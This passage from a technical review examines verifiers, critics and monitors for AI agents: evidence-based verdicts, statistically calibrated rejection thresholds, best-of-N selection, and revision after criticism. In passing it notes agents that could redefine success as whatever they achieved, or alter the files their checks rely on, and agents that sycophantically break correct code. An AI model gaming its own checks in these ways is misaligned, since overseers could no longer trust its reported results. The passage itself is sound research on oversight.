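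An executable check can test for something the task doesn't require, so a correct run can fail it. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a manual review of runs on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. The reviewers found no errors among the runs that the benchmark's scripts had passed, but found correct runs among those the scripts had failed. One task asked the agent to identify a photo of Mount Hua and rename the file after the mountain. The agent chose "Mount Huashan.jpg". The script accepted "Huashan Mountain.jpg", "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Hua.jpg", but not that name, so the failed check showed only that the agent had picked a name its writers hadn't thought of.

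Sun and colleagues designed Agent-as-a-Verifier to distinguish doubt from refutation, and compared it with Kwok and colleagues' tournament. It produces a verdict with evidence attached instead of a score. It starts from the task, the record of the run, the agent's final answer and the files the agent left behind, and uses language models in six separate roles.

One model breaks the agent's work into claims, such as "the crash came from an unset variable" and "the issue is fixed". A second lists the checks each claim must pass. For the final claim, the second model is given the task and basic information about the starting files, but nothing the agent did or wrote, so the agent can't redefine success as whatever it achieved. A third model tests the list by looking for a wrong result that would pass every check and, to guard against false rejections, a correct result that would fail one.

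Three more models then choose a procedure for each check, run it, and judge whether it tested the condition. An ordinary program combines the results into one of five verdicts.

| Verdict | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Verified | All checks held on decisive evidence, including evidence from the delivered files |
| Supported | All checks held, but some of the evidence depends on stated assumptions |
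| Partial | Every check that could run held, but at least one was impossible to run |
| Unverified | A check or its review didn't finish, an objection to the list still stands, or the evidence comes only from the record of the run |
| Refuted | Decisive evidence shows that the result breaks a requirement of the task |

In the SymPy example, a checker would call kernS on the input from the bug report. If the function still crashed, the patch would be refuted. If the checking program itself crashed before it reached kernS, the patch would be unverified, and the crash would not be evidence against it. On one real task, the agent had to outline cells in images, and the decisive check needed an image model that the test environment couldn't run. All five attempts came out as unverified.

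Several rules make it hard to refute a result. Contrary evidence that isn't decisive counts as a failed check, which leads to a verdict of "unverified". Failing to follow a recommendation in the task, as opposed to a requirement, doesn't refute the result. Neither does an error in the agent's reasoning, because the final claim has its own checks. For example, an agent that misdiagnoses a bug but happens to fix it can still get a good verdict.

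A refutation also leaves something others can test. One Terminal-Bench task asked for a fast function that finds a matrix's dominant eigenvalue λ and a matching eigenvector v, such that multiplying v by the matrix gives nearly the same result as multiplying it by λ. An agent's solution passed the benchmark's tests, but the verifier tried 4,083 matrices and found a two-by-two matrix on which rounding made the function return the wrong vector. The matrix's entries ranged in size from below 1 to more than 10²³. The second components of the two products should have matched, but one was 0.53 and the other was 0. Anyone can check this by running the function on that matrix.

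This approach costs far more than a score. Checking one run took tens of minutes, whereas the tournament's comparisons took seconds each.

The verifier also wrongly refuted runs that had passed the benchmark. One task required version 1.36.8 of a software package, and the agent had run a command to display the version. A fault in the converted record had replaced the command's output with a list of files, so the verifier couldn't find the number and refuted the run. On a video-processing task, the instructions named three permitted libraries, and the verifier refuted a run because its code also imported `sys`, a module built into Python.

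Sun and colleagues repeated both checks with a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, in all six roles. In the first case, the reviewing model rejected a missing line of output as proof that the version was wrong, and the verdict changed to "verified". The stronger model still refuted the video run, because it read the list of libraries as literally as the original model had.

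## Setting a threshold that limits how many correct runs are rejected

To reject no more than one correct run in ten, a developer has to set the threshold using the scores of runs already known to be correct. Rejecting every run that scores below 0.1 doesn't guarantee that limit. *E-valuator*, first published in December 2025 and revised in May 2026, sets a threshold this way for verifiers that score a run after each action. Its limit holds on average over runs like those used to set the threshold, so it can still reject a rare kind of correct run much more often.

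### What rejecting below 0.1 guarantees

If scores are calibrated, at most 10% of the runs that score below 0.1 are correct. As the previous section's example of easier and harder tasks illustrated, that doesn't limit the share of correct runs that the developer loses, which also depends on how many runs score that low and how often the agent succeeds:

false rejection rate = share of runs rejected × success rate among rejected runs ÷ base rate

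In an extreme example from *E-valuator*, a calibrated verifier scores 99% of runs at 0.005 and the other 1% at 0.5. A threshold of 0.01 rejects about half of all correct runs, even though it looks very cautious. This happens because the large low-scoring group contains about as many correct runs as the small high-scoring one.

### Checking after every step

A verifier that scores a run after each action has many chances to reject it. Suppose each check rejects 2% of the correct runs that reach it, independently of the other checks. A correct run then passes all 40 checks in a 40-action run with probability 0.98⁴⁰, or about 0.45, so the verifier rejects about 55% of correct runs of that length.

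Real checks aren't independent, since a run that looks odd at step 10 often still looks odd at step 11. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two checks that each pass 98% of correct runs. Together they pass 98% if both reject the same runs, but only 96% if they reject different ones. By the same reasoning, 40 such checks could reject anywhere from 2% to 80% of correct runs, and the error rate at each step isn't enough to determine where in that range the total falls.

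### Choosing the threshold from correct runs

*E-valuator* avoids this problem by setting the threshold on whole runs.

1. The developer collects runs with known outcomes, records the verifier's score after each action, and splits the runs randomly into two halves. One half is for designing a statistic and the other for setting the threshold.
2. The statistic, M, turns the scores so far into a measure of suspicion at each step. The simplest choice is 1 minus the latest score.
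3. For each correct run in the second half, the developer records the highest value that M reaches at any step.
4. The developer sorts these n maxima from lowest to highest and uses the k-th as the threshold. A new run fails as soon as its M exceeds that value.

Taking the maximum accounts for repeated checking, because a run crosses the threshold at some step exactly when its maximum is above the threshold. This holds for runs of any length, however much the checks overlap.

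The position k is the smallest whole number j that satisfies

Pr[Binomial(n, 1 − α) ≥ j] ≤ δ

α is the share of correct runs the developer is willing to reject, and δ is the risk that an unlucky sample produces a threshold that rejects more. Let q be the value that a share α of all correct runs exceed. Each maximum in the sample has a 1 − α chance of falling below q. The k-th smallest maximum is too strict a threshold if it is below q, which happens only if at least k of the n maxima fall below q. The formula keeps the probability of this at or below δ.

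The overall probability of rejecting a correct run is then at most α + δ. For an overall limit of 10%, *E-valuator* sets α to 0.09 and δ to 0.01. With 100 correct runs, k is 98, so the threshold rejects two of the 100. With 1,000 correct runs, it can reject about 7%, because a larger sample leaves less doubt about the true rejection rate.

With too few correct runs, even the highest maximum isn't a safe enough threshold, and the method rejects nothing. The minimum number is

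n = log δ ÷ log(1 − α), rounded up

For α = 0.09 and δ = 0.01, this is 4.605 ÷ 0.0943 = 48.8, rounded up to 49 correct runs. The results below are for other limits, split between α and δ in the same 9:1 ratio.

| Overall limit | α | δ | Correct runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.04 | 8 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.01 | 49 |
| 5% | 0.045 | 0.005 | 116 |
| 1% | 0.009 | 0.001 | 765 |

Failed runs don't count towards these totals, and neither does the half of the data used to design the statistic. For a 10% limit, a developer whose agent succeeds 20% of the time would need to label about 490 runs.

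A less strict rule comes from conformal prediction, a family of methods that set limits by ranking a new case among past ones. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), a paper on robot control, applies it to the same maxima. For a 10% limit and 100 correct runs, the rule sets the threshold at the 91st maximum and rejects nine of the 100, while the stricter rule rejects two. The 10% limit holds on average across the samples a developer might have drawn, so the threshold from any one sample may reject more than 10% of correct runs. Ruan and colleagues found that a conformal rule saved more computation than a binomial one but could miss its target when the calibration set was small.

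### Using the whole history of scores

The threshold procedure works with any statistic, but some statistics catch more failures than others. If the statistic is 1 minus the latest score, the threshold has to allow for the brief dips common in correct runs, such as when a trial edit breaks a test. A failing run whose scores are mediocre throughout may never dip far enough to cross that threshold.

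*E-valuator* instead uses a density ratio, which is the likelihood ratio from the previous section applied to the full sequence of scores:

M = probability of these scores in a failed run ÷ probability of these scores in a correct run

Nobody knows these two probabilities directly, so the method estimates their ratio. For each step, it fits a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, that predicts the chance g of success from all the scores so far. Bayes' rule then gives

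M = [(1 − g) ÷ g] × [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)]

If the base rate is 0.6 and the regression gives a run a 0.2 chance of success after its third action, M is 4 × 1.5, or 6. The run's scores up to that point are six times as likely in a failed run as in a correct one. The regression can learn that a score of 0.4 is normal after one action but suggests failure after five, or that a steady decline is a stronger sign of failure than a single dip.

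The mathematical argument for this statistic compares the developer to a gambler who bets at each step that the run will fail. If the run is correct, the game is fair, so the gambler's money shouldn't grow on average. If the run is failing, betting according to the density ratio gives the fastest expected growth on a logarithmic scale, so the statistic should tend to reach a high value early.

If the ratio were exact, the developer could set the threshold without the sorted maxima, because Ville's inequality guarantees that at most 10% of correct runs would ever reach a ratio of 10. An estimated ratio can break that guarantee, so *E-valuator* still takes its threshold from correct runs. A poor estimate then makes the method miss more failures, but the limit on false rejections still holds.

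### Tests on questions and mathematics

*E-valuator* reports experiments on six datasets with three agents. Two of the agents, Aviary and OctoTools, call tools. Their verifier was Claude Haiku 3.5, prompted to write a probability of success after each call. The third agent was Claude Sonnet 4 reasoning step by step, and a reward model trained on mathematics scored it. Each experiment used 20% of the runs for calibration and the rest for testing, repeated over 50 random splits.

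The table shows the results on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles, with the limit on rejected correct runs set at 40%. The last column is the likelihood ratio of a rejection.

| Method | Correct runs rejected | Failed runs caught | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject when the raw score falls below 0.4 | 60% | 84% | 1.4 |
| Estimated density ratio, variant of Ville's threshold | 41% | 84% | 2.0 |
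| Estimated density ratio, threshold from correct runs | 31% | 78% | 2.5 |
| Raw score, threshold from correct runs | 12% | 36% | 3.0 |

The raw score led to far more correct runs being rejected than the limit allowed. Recalibrating it with isotonic regression didn't reliably keep rejections within the limit. The variant of Ville's threshold went slightly over, probably because of errors in the estimated ratio. Both methods that set their threshold using correct runs stayed within the limit, but the density ratio caught more than twice as many failures as the other.

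In the last row, the procedure used only 12 of the 40 percentage points it was allowed, so the row doesn't show that raw scores always perform this badly. The procedure may have left the rest unused because a verifier that writes out its probabilities tends to repeat round numbers. If many correct runs share the same maximum, a threshold has to keep all of them or reject all of them. *PrefixGuard* (2026) documents this problem in monitors that sort runs into a few risk levels. With a 10% limit, 25 of its 48 monitors never raised an alert on a test run, because too many correct runs had reached the highest level during calibration.

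On all six datasets, using the density ratio with a threshold set using correct runs kept the share of correct runs rejected within every limit tested, even though the verifiers were weak, with AUCs between 0.59 and 0.70. A better verifier would catch more failures at the same limit.

The method also tended to stop failing runs sooner. On the MATH competition problems with a limit of 30%, it stopped them after 5.5 steps on average, while every alternative took at least 6.8. On HotpotQA with a limit of 40%, it took 3.2 steps, compared with 4.3 for the same threshold procedure on raw scores. Raw scores with that procedure stopped failures earlier only on AIME.

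On MATH, the method did little better than skipping problems at random. It used 84% of the original tokens, and accuracy fell from 57% to 49%. Skipping 16% of the problems at random would save about the same number of tokens and give about 48% accuracy. Raw scores, with or without recalibration or the threshold procedure, needed more than 98% of the tokens to reach accuracy similar to the method's. The advantage over random skipping was larger in the best result, where the method kept 90% of the agent's accuracy on one dataset with 80% of the tokens. Random skipping would have kept about 80% of the accuracy.

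### When new runs differ from the calibration runs

The guarantee assumes that new correct runs come from the same distribution as the calibration runs. Random splits of one dataset meet that assumption by design. It may fail when a developer changes the agent or gives it a different kind of task.

In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested a similar threshold on coding agents. Their monitor reads the agent's three most recent steps and estimates the chance of failure, first at step 5 and then every three steps. They took the highest score from each of 90 successful runs and set the threshold to stop at most 5% of those runs, or four. They then applied the same threshold to GPT-5.6 Luna's runs on two benchmarks.

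| Benchmark | Successful runs stopped | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 1.0% | 0.622 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 27.8% | 0.614 |

The AUCs, which compare steps at similar cost, did not indicate this difference. Liang and colleagues suggest that longer runs contributed, because they allow more checks. However, the median successful run had 13 steps on Verified and 16 on Pro, which allows only one more check (four instead of three). One extra check seems unlikely to have raised the rate from 1% to 28%, so successful runs on Pro probably also got higher failure scores at each check.

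Their rule was less strict than the binomial one. With 90 runs, α = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the binomial rule wouldn't have allowed the threshold to stop any of the calibration runs. A higher threshold would have stopped fewer runs on Pro, but nobody could have calculated from the calibration runs alone how different the new benchmark would be.

A threshold with a formal bound can fail in the same way. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) describes monitors that use a model's internal activations to raise alarms about agent runs. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for tool-using agents, one threshold had a 95% upper bound of 8.9% on its false alarm rate, but in testing it flagged 18.7% of the runs that shouldn't have triggered an alarm. If the calibration and test runs had come from the same distribution, the probability of a result at least that bad would have been about 0.2%.

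A developer can guard against some of these failures by testing the finished policy on new runs. Ruan and colleagues set a separate threshold for each of an agent's first six rounds and search thousands of combinations for the one that saves the most computing. Such a wide search could pick a combination that looked safe only by chance, so they describe an optional check in which the developer applies the chosen thresholds, unchanged, to successful runs that weren't used in the search. If a 95% lower bound on the share of these runs that survive is below the target, the system stops no runs. By the earlier formula with δ = 0.05, certifying a survival rate of 98% takes 149 successful runs even if all of them survive, and certifying 99% takes 299. The new runs must also resemble those the agent will face in use, and the developer needs fresh labelled data if the distribution changes.

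In software repair, *Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tries a formal method called Learn then Test. The method checks candidate rules against a risk limit in a fixed order, starting with the most cautious, and keeps the last one that passes before the first failure. The rules stopped an agent after its own tests had passed a set number of times on the same patch, and didn't use a verifier's score. Stopping then risks submitting a faulty patch that the agent would later have repaired. The limit was that stopping early should lose a successful outcome in no more than 2% of all runs.

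On 460 calibration runs with mini-SWE-agent, stopping after four passes met the limit, but stopping after three didn't, because the upper bound on its loss was 2.8%. The four-pass rule saved only 4% of the cost on new tasks. Stopping after two passes would have saved about 20%, with measured losses of 0.6% and 1.3% on two sets of new tasks, but the calibration sample was too small to show in advance that this was safe. With a different agent, SWE-agent, the procedure again selected four passes. That saved 32% on new tasks with a measured loss of 1.3%, but the upper bound was 2.6%, so the planned confirmation failed. Yang and colleagues later corrected how they scored patches but didn't recompute these figures.

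In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, a paper on coding agents, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) searched a grid of settings for one that would stop about 5% of successful runs, but they gave no bound on how far the true rate could exceed 5%.

Labels are also a problem in software repair. The datasets in *E-valuator* cover mathematics and question answering, where the correct answer is usually known. For a coding agent, a "correct" calibration run normally means one that passed the tests, so the guarantee doesn't cover valid patches that fail faulty tests. A threshold could reject no more than 10% of the runs labelled correct and still reject every such patch.

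### A limit on the average

Even with perfect labels and no change in distribution, the limit applies to correct runs as a whole, not to each kind separately. Suppose 95% of an agent's correct runs take a familiar approach and 5% take an unusual one. A threshold that rejected 5% of the familiar runs and all of the unusual ones would reject 9.75% of correct runs, which is within a 10% limit.

Correct runs on hard tasks are at particular risk of rejection when a monitor scores runs early. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 147,002 coding runs, including many repeated attempts at the same tasks. A small language model was trained to predict the outcome from a run's first 20,000 tokens. Its AUC for distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task was 0.50, no better than chance. Simpler predictors did no better, though early information helped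 a little in ranking runs across tasks.

A low early score from such a monitor mostly means that the task looks hard. If a tenth of an agent's correct runs are on hard tasks, a threshold could reject all of those, accept every correct run on easier tasks, and still meet a 10% limit. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) recommends reporting AUC within each software issue alongside the pooled figure, which would reveal when a monitor is mostly measuring task difficulty. Verifiers that read finished runs have more information, so the result for early scores may not apply to them.

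Repeated attempts at the same task also reduce the effective sample size. The binomial formula assumes independent runs, but in Srinivasan and colleagues' data, the outcomes of attempts at the same task had a correlation of 0.71 to 0.82. Forty-nine correct runs spread over five tasks are therefore much weaker evidence than one correct run on each of 49 tasks. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* accounts for this in a set of web tasks by counting the templates behind them. Only 23 templates were suitable for calibration, while a 10% limit required 29 and a 5% limit required 59.

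A developer who knows which kinds of run matter can set a separate threshold for each. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) does this for tool calls. It gives each type of argument its own threshold and its own limit on how often the system lets a harmful argument through, and it pools types that have too few examples. The same approach also works for limiting how often the system rejects a good argument.

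Separate thresholds need far more data. With ten kinds of task and a 10% limit, the developer needs at least 490 correct runs just to set them. Small groups can also give erratic results under less demanding rules. In *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026), a single conformal threshold with a 90% target covered between 86.7% and 92.3% of people, depending on the group. Separate thresholds widened this gap because those for small groups were based on only a few people. In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026), which studied predictions about Alzheimer's disease, a shared threshold failed groups with more extreme errors than the overall population, and separate thresholds failed groups with few patients.

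The developer must also be able to assign a run to a group before knowing whether it is correct. Grouping by code repository or programming language would work, but grouping by "unusual and correct" would not. The developer might instead use a visible sign of an unusual approach, such as a patch to a file that most other attempts did not change. A 10% limit for that group would still require 49 correct runs with the same sign, and these would take longer to collect for rarer approaches.

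## Picking, stopping and retrying in coding tasks

When a verifier gives a correct attempt a low score, the harm depends on how the developer uses the score. If the agent makes several attempts and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one, the mistake often does no harm, because another correct attempt may still score highest. If the developer uses the score to decide whether to start again or send the work back to the agent, the mistake can waste an attempt or lead the agent to break a correct patch.

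### Choosing among several attempts

Best-of-N selection compares scores only within a task, so a low score on a correct attempt matters only when no other correct attempt scores well. Suppose a verifier gives low scores to 30% of correct attempts. If a task has three correct attempts and the errors are independent, all three score low only 2.7% of the time, compared with 30% for a task with one correct attempt. But the errors may not be independent, because attempts at the same task can share an unusual approach that the verifier scores low.

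False high scores become more harmful as the number of attempts grows. If each wrong attempt has an independent 5% chance of outscoring every correct one, the chance that at least one does so is 23% with five wrong attempts and 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰) with 20.

Choosing among attempts has still improved results. Wang (2025), in *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model*, reported that an earlier OpenHands critic raised the success rate from 60.6% to 66.4% by picking from five attempts. The table compares this with other results on SWE-bench Verified. The last column shows each verifier's improvement as a share of what a perfect verifier would achieve by always picking a correct attempt when there was one.

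| Verifier | Attempts per task | Success rate, one attempt | Success rate, chosen attempt | At least one correct | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | 16 | 20.6% | 32.0% | 42.8% | 51% |
| Earlier OpenHands critic (Wang) | 5 | 60.6% | 66.4% | – | – |
| SWE-RM, on Qwen3-Coder-Flash | 32 | 51.6% | 62.0% | – | – |
| SWE-RM, on Qwen3-Coder-Max | 32 | 67.0% | 74.6% | – | – |
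| Wang and colleagues, tasks with mixed outcomes | 8 | 57.9% | 73.8% | 100% | 38% |
| Kwok and colleagues | 3 | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |

The rows differ in agents and numbers of attempts, so they can't be used to rank the verifiers. In the last row, the three attempts came from three different models, which averaged 76.1%. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 76.8% alone, so selection added only 1.4 points over always using that model.

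Shum and colleagues also compared SWE-RM with two methods that choose patches by running tests written by a language model. On Qwen3-Coder-Max, these methods had success rates of 65.0% and 67.6%, about the same as a single attempt. They helped more with the weakest agent, OpenHands-LM-32B, raising its success rate from 37.2% to 42.4% and 44.2%. SWE-RM still did better.

### When more attempts lead to worse choices

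With a poor verifier, extra attempts can lower the success rate. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of its attempts at a task, but 2% of its attempts contain a fault that makes the verifier score them above all others. With 32 attempts, there is a 48% chance that at least one has this fault and a faulty attempt is picked. Even if the verifier makes no other mistakes, the picked attempt is correct only about 52% of the time, compared with 80% for a single attempt.

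Shum and colleagues found that verifiers trained on fewer than 5,000 runs could get worse at selection as the number of attempts grew, while those trained on more than 20,000 generally improved. They suggest that a larger set of attempts is more likely to include one unlike anything in the training data, and that a single mistakenly high score can then determine which attempt is picked.

Nebius reports the same decline for its regression critic. It also used the critic to guide an agent during a run, by scoring possible next steps and taking the highest-scoring one. The scores of failing runs rose as the search went on, but results did not improve to match.

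The critic models from Wang and colleagues show both patterns. The table gives success rates on the 148 tasks where at least one of eight attempts succeeded and at least one failed.

| Critic's training | Best of 2 | Best of 4 | Best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark outcomes only | 49.2% | 44.2% | 45.6% |
| Adding code survival from real use | 65.3% | 68.7% | 63.6% |
| Adding code survival and behavioural features | 66.7% | 72.6% | 73.8% |
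| Random choice | 57.8% | 57.8% | 57.9% |

The critic in the second row did best with four attempts and did five points worse with eight. A developer who tested it with only four attempts would not have seen the drop.

### Why strict and lenient critics can choose equally well

Nebius found that a lenient critic, which accepted most correct runs but also many incorrect ones, selected runs about as well as a strict critic, which rejected most incorrect runs but also many correct ones. To see how this can happen, consider a simplified example in which an agent makes three attempts, one of them correct. The developer picks at random among the attempts the critic accepts, or among all three if it accepts none.

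| | Strict critic | Lenient critic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of accepting a correct attempt | 40% | 95% |
| Chance of accepting an incorrect attempt | 5% | 50% |
| Chance that the developer picks the correct attempt | 56% | 56% |
| Chance that the critic accepts at least one attempt | 46% | 99% |
| Chance that the pick is correct when the critic accepts something | 83% | 56% |

The strict critic often rejects the correct attempt, but when it does accept it, it accepts few incorrect ones as well. The lenient critic nearly always accepts the correct attempt, but the developer then has to guess between it and the incorrect attempts that were also accepted. Both do much better than choosing at random, which is right 33% of the time.

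As the last two rows show, a strict critic is useful if the developer can run the agent again or ask a person whenever the critic accepts nothing. Nebius likewise recommends strict critics when accepting a faulty run would have serious consequences or when there is spare computing for another attempt. Strictness has no advantage in this example if the developer must submit one of the three attempts.

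The critic trained with balanced rewards did worst at selection. With only 50 tasks, each task accounts for two percentage points, so small differences between the critics mean little.

### Combining scores with tests

The *R2E-Gym* project combined a learned verifier with tests in 2025, and DeepSWE adopted a similar process. Han, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LatentSift*, describe its four stages:

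1. A verifier reads every attempt and keeps the higher-scoring half.
2. The project's existing tests check whether the remaining patches break anything.
3. Tests written by a language model check the new behaviour.
4. The verifier's scores decide between the patches that are left.

A low score in the first stage can remove a correct patch before any test runs. Han and colleagues measured how often at least one correct patch remained after this stage, using 16 attempts per task by the DeepSWE agent. Among tasks with at least one correct patch, the higher-scoring half of the attempts contained one 97.4% of the time. A random half contained one 93.2% of the time, a high rate because many of these tasks had several correct patches.

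The first stage therefore lost every correct patch on 2.6% of the solvable tasks. This percentage gives little indication of how many individual correct patches were discarded, because it excludes any task where at least one correct patch remained.

Verifying all 16 attempts at a task used about 1.05 million tokens, more than the 850,000 the agent needed to produce them. Han and colleagues replaced the first reading of the attempts with LatentSift, which uses the internal states that the agent's model computed during its run. LatentSift compares these states with stored ones from successful and failed runs and combines the result with a small learned scorer. This cut verification tokens by 62%. The final success rate was 60.1%, compared with 59.3% for the original process, a difference of only four tasks.

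A much simpler rule, keeping the eight attempts with the fewest steps, also worked fairly well. It preserved a correct patch on 95.3% of DeepSWE's solvable tasks. On runs by R2E-Gym's own agent, it preserved one on 92.4%, slightly more than LatentSift's 92.1%. Part of a learned filter's success may therefore come from recognising long runs.

### Choosing by evidence

Agent-as-a-Verifier can also choose between attempts by ranking its verdicts from "verified" down to "refuted". On the 36 Terminal-Bench tasks with both passing and failing runs, Sun and colleagues credited it with 30 successes, compared with 24 for Kwok and colleagues' tournament using the same model.

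This comparison probably overstates the advantage. With a stronger setup that used token probabilities, the tournament's published result was equivalent to about 28 of the 36. Sun and colleagues also counted a task as a success if any run tied for first place passed. A developer who had to submit one run would sometimes pick a failing one from the tie, and ties are more likely with five possible verdicts than with a continuous score.

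False rejections can still affect a choice based on evidence. In two of the six failures, the verifier rejected the only passing run because it read one requirement too literally. In two others, it approved a failing run, partly because its checks relied on files the agent had changed. In the last two, it couldn't run the decisive checks and had little basis for choosing.

### Stopping at the first high score

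A developer can save computing by scoring each attempt as it finishes and stopping at the first one that scores high enough. Wang and colleagues tested this with a threshold of 0.5 and at most eight attempts. They report that their best critic for best-of-eight selection, trained on code survival and behavioural features, beat random choice by 17.7 percentage points, with an average of 1.35 attempts. The 83% saving they report is relative to always making eight attempts, and the method still uses 35% more attempts than making just one.

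The paper presents the 17.7 points as a gain on the 148 tasks with mixed outcomes, where random choice succeeds 57.9% of the time. That is hard to reconcile with its other results. The critic trained only on benchmarks did 12.3 points worse than random when choosing among eight attempts, yet its reported gain from early stopping is 12.9 points, and all seven critics in the comparison gained at least 12.8 points.

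A mismatched baseline would explain this. In another of their tests, random choice succeeded 73.2% of the time and the best critic 77.8%, a difference of 4.6 points. The same critic's gain of 15.9 points on 148 tasks is about 24 tasks, or 4.7 points across the benchmark's 500. Because the two differences nearly match, the 73.2% appears to be the success rate of random choice on all 500 tasks.

If Wang and colleagues measured early stopping on all 500 tasks but subtracted the 57.9% measured on only the mixed tasks, even a useless critic would appear to add 15.3 points. The table subtracts those 15.3 points from each result.

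| Critic's training | Reported gain from early stopping | Average attempts | Gain after correction | Gain from best-of-eight, mixed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark outcomes only | +12.9 | 5.12 | −2.4 | −12.3 |
| Merging | +13.7 | 4.13 | −1.6 | −0.8 |
| Merging and features | +18.4 | 1.44 | +3.1 | +14.2 |
| Full survival | +19.1 | 1.76 | +3.8 | +5.7 |
| Surviving fraction and features | +12.8 | 4.80 | −2.5 | −12.3 |
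| At least half surviving, and features | +18.4 | 1.48 | +3.1 | +14.2 |
| Full survival and features | +17.7 | 1.35 | +2.4 | +15.9 |

After the correction, the critics that beat random at selection are the same ones that beat random at early stopping. This makes the mismatch likely, but it is inferred from the published figures, and only the evaluation code could confirm it. If the inference is right, the critic behind the headline result gained about 2.4 points on the whole benchmark, or about 8 points on the mixed tasks, which would still be a useful gain for 0.35 extra attempts.

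The published recall figures don't show how many correct runs the 0.5 threshold rejected. Recall is the share of correct runs that a critic accepts. It was 0.98 for the critic with full survival and features, and 0.99 for the critic trained only on benchmarks. Yet the benchmark-only critic triggered 4.12 extra attempts per task. Each task allows at most seven, so this critic must have rejected the first attempt on at least 59% of tasks. Fewer than half of the attempts were wrong, so it must have rejected many correct ones too. The recall figures must therefore come from a different threshold or a different set of runs.

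By the same reasoning, the critic that averaged 1.35 attempts rejected the first attempt on between 5% and 35% of tasks. The published figures don't show how many of those rejected attempts were correct.

### Starting again or revising

After a low score, a developer can either discard the attempt and start again or ask the agent to revise it, and the two options call for different thresholds.

If q is the probability that the current attempt is correct and p is the probability that a new attempt would be correct, restarting improves the chance of success only when p is greater than q. An agent's average success rate can be a misleading estimate of p. If the score is low because the task is hard, a new attempt will probably do poorly too, and restarting may just cost more money.

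Revision depends on two other probabilities. Let r be the chance that the agent repairs an incorrect patch and d the chance that it breaks a correct one. Revision increases the chance of success when

(1 − q) × r > q × d, or equivalently q < r ÷ (r + d)

If the agent repairs 20% of incorrect patches and breaks 5% of correct ones, revision helps whenever q, the probability that the patch is correct, is below 0.8. If it repairs only 5% of incorrect patches, the limit falls to 0.5. Accounting for the extra work lowers both limits. Ignoring that work, a threshold of 0.6 is right only if the scores are calibrated and the agent is 1.5 times as likely to repair an incorrect patch as to break a correct one.

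According to OpenHands' *Critic (Experimental)*, the command-line agent must revise its work, up to three times, if it scores below the default threshold of 0.6 or if the critic gives any specific problem a probability above 0.75. OpenHands' *Critic*, which covers the company's Agent Canvas interface, gives the same score threshold and limit on revisions. Revision is off until the user enables it, and OpenHands labels the critic experimental.

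Neither guide gives evidence for 0.6 or 0.75. The early-stopping test doesn't support either threshold, because it used 0.5 and moved on to a separate attempt instead of revising the old one. OpenHands' *Iterative Refinement with Critic Model Example* sets the threshold to 0.7, but according to a comment in the code, the higher value makes extra rounds more likely and so demonstrates the feature better.

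The default threshold could send a lot of good work back to the agent. About 54% of the real segments in Wang and colleagues' test counted as successes, so a calibrated critic's average score on them would be 0.54, which is below the threshold. A run that such a critic scores at 0.55 is more likely to be right than wrong, yet in OpenHands' examples the message to the agent begins with a statement that the task appears incomplete.

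The rule for specific problems can send a run back despite a good score. In OpenHands' example, a run with a 70% chance of success is sent back because the critic puts the probability of insufficient testing at 82%. More testing may still be worthwhile, but the warning is little reason to think the code is wrong, because insufficient testing was a clear sign of failure on benchmarks but not in Wang and colleagues' data from real use.

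### What happens to correct work that goes back

Agents sometimes break correct patches even without critical feedback. *Termination Lag* (2026) examined coding runs that reached a correct patch at some point and found that 1–8% ended with an incorrect one, depending on the model and benchmark. The first patch was already correct in 38–82% of the runs examined, so agents often kept working when there was nothing left to fix.

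These figures are for work the agent chose to continue. If a critic's message caused the same amount of damage, the agent would have to repair between 1.5% and 12% of incorrect patches for the OpenHands threshold of 0.6 to break even. Telling the agent that its work is incomplete could easily do more damage.

Mistaken criticism can lead agents to make unnecessary changes. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026), agents edited source files after more than half of the mistaken complaints they received, and some of those edits broke working code. Not every edit does harm, so the edit rate isn't a measurement of d.

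Telling agents to stand firm caused the opposite problem. One model given such rules left the code unchanged after 54–70% of valid bug reports about unfinished work. It worked better to have the agent record what it had tested before it read the complaint. The agent could then ask for a case that failed instead of rewriting code that passed. This reduced unnecessary edits by 38–60% and, for one model, raised the share of completed tasks from 55% to 70%. Agents using this method also attempted a fix for every valid report in the comparison, though there were only 11.

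Those complaints were made in conversation, and a critic's numerical score may affect an agent differently. No published study appears to measure how often a false low score leads a coding agent to break a correct patch.

Revision can be worthwhile when an agent receives specific evidence. Sun and colleagues' verifier gave a working agent failed checks and counterexamples, and could send it back up to three times for each final claim. The agent solved 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks with the verifier and 63 without it. With the verifier, it solved 16 tasks that it had failed without it, but failed six that it had solved. If the verifier had made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 5% of the time.

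Each version made only one attempt per task, so some results would differ by chance, and the six losses aren't necessarily patches that the agent broke. The verifier also increased the running time roughly tenfold, and the comparison doesn't show what the plain agent could have done with that much extra time.

*ExecCritic* (2026) lets the agent override a mistaken rejection. A test generated for the task checks each patch, and the agent can make up to five revisions. If a patch passes, the system submits it immediately, so later revisions can't damage it. If it fails, the agent can still submit it when the test appears incomplete, too specific or wrong. This protects correct work only if the agent recognises that the test is faulty. After five failed revisions, the system submits the latest patch, even if an earlier one was correct.

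A developer can reduce that risk by saving every version. If the critic scores the original 0.45 and the revision 0.40, the developer has little reason to replace the original. Some risk remains, because a critic that gave a correct but unusual patch a low score may give a higher score to a conventional patch that is wrong.

### Filtering patches before human review

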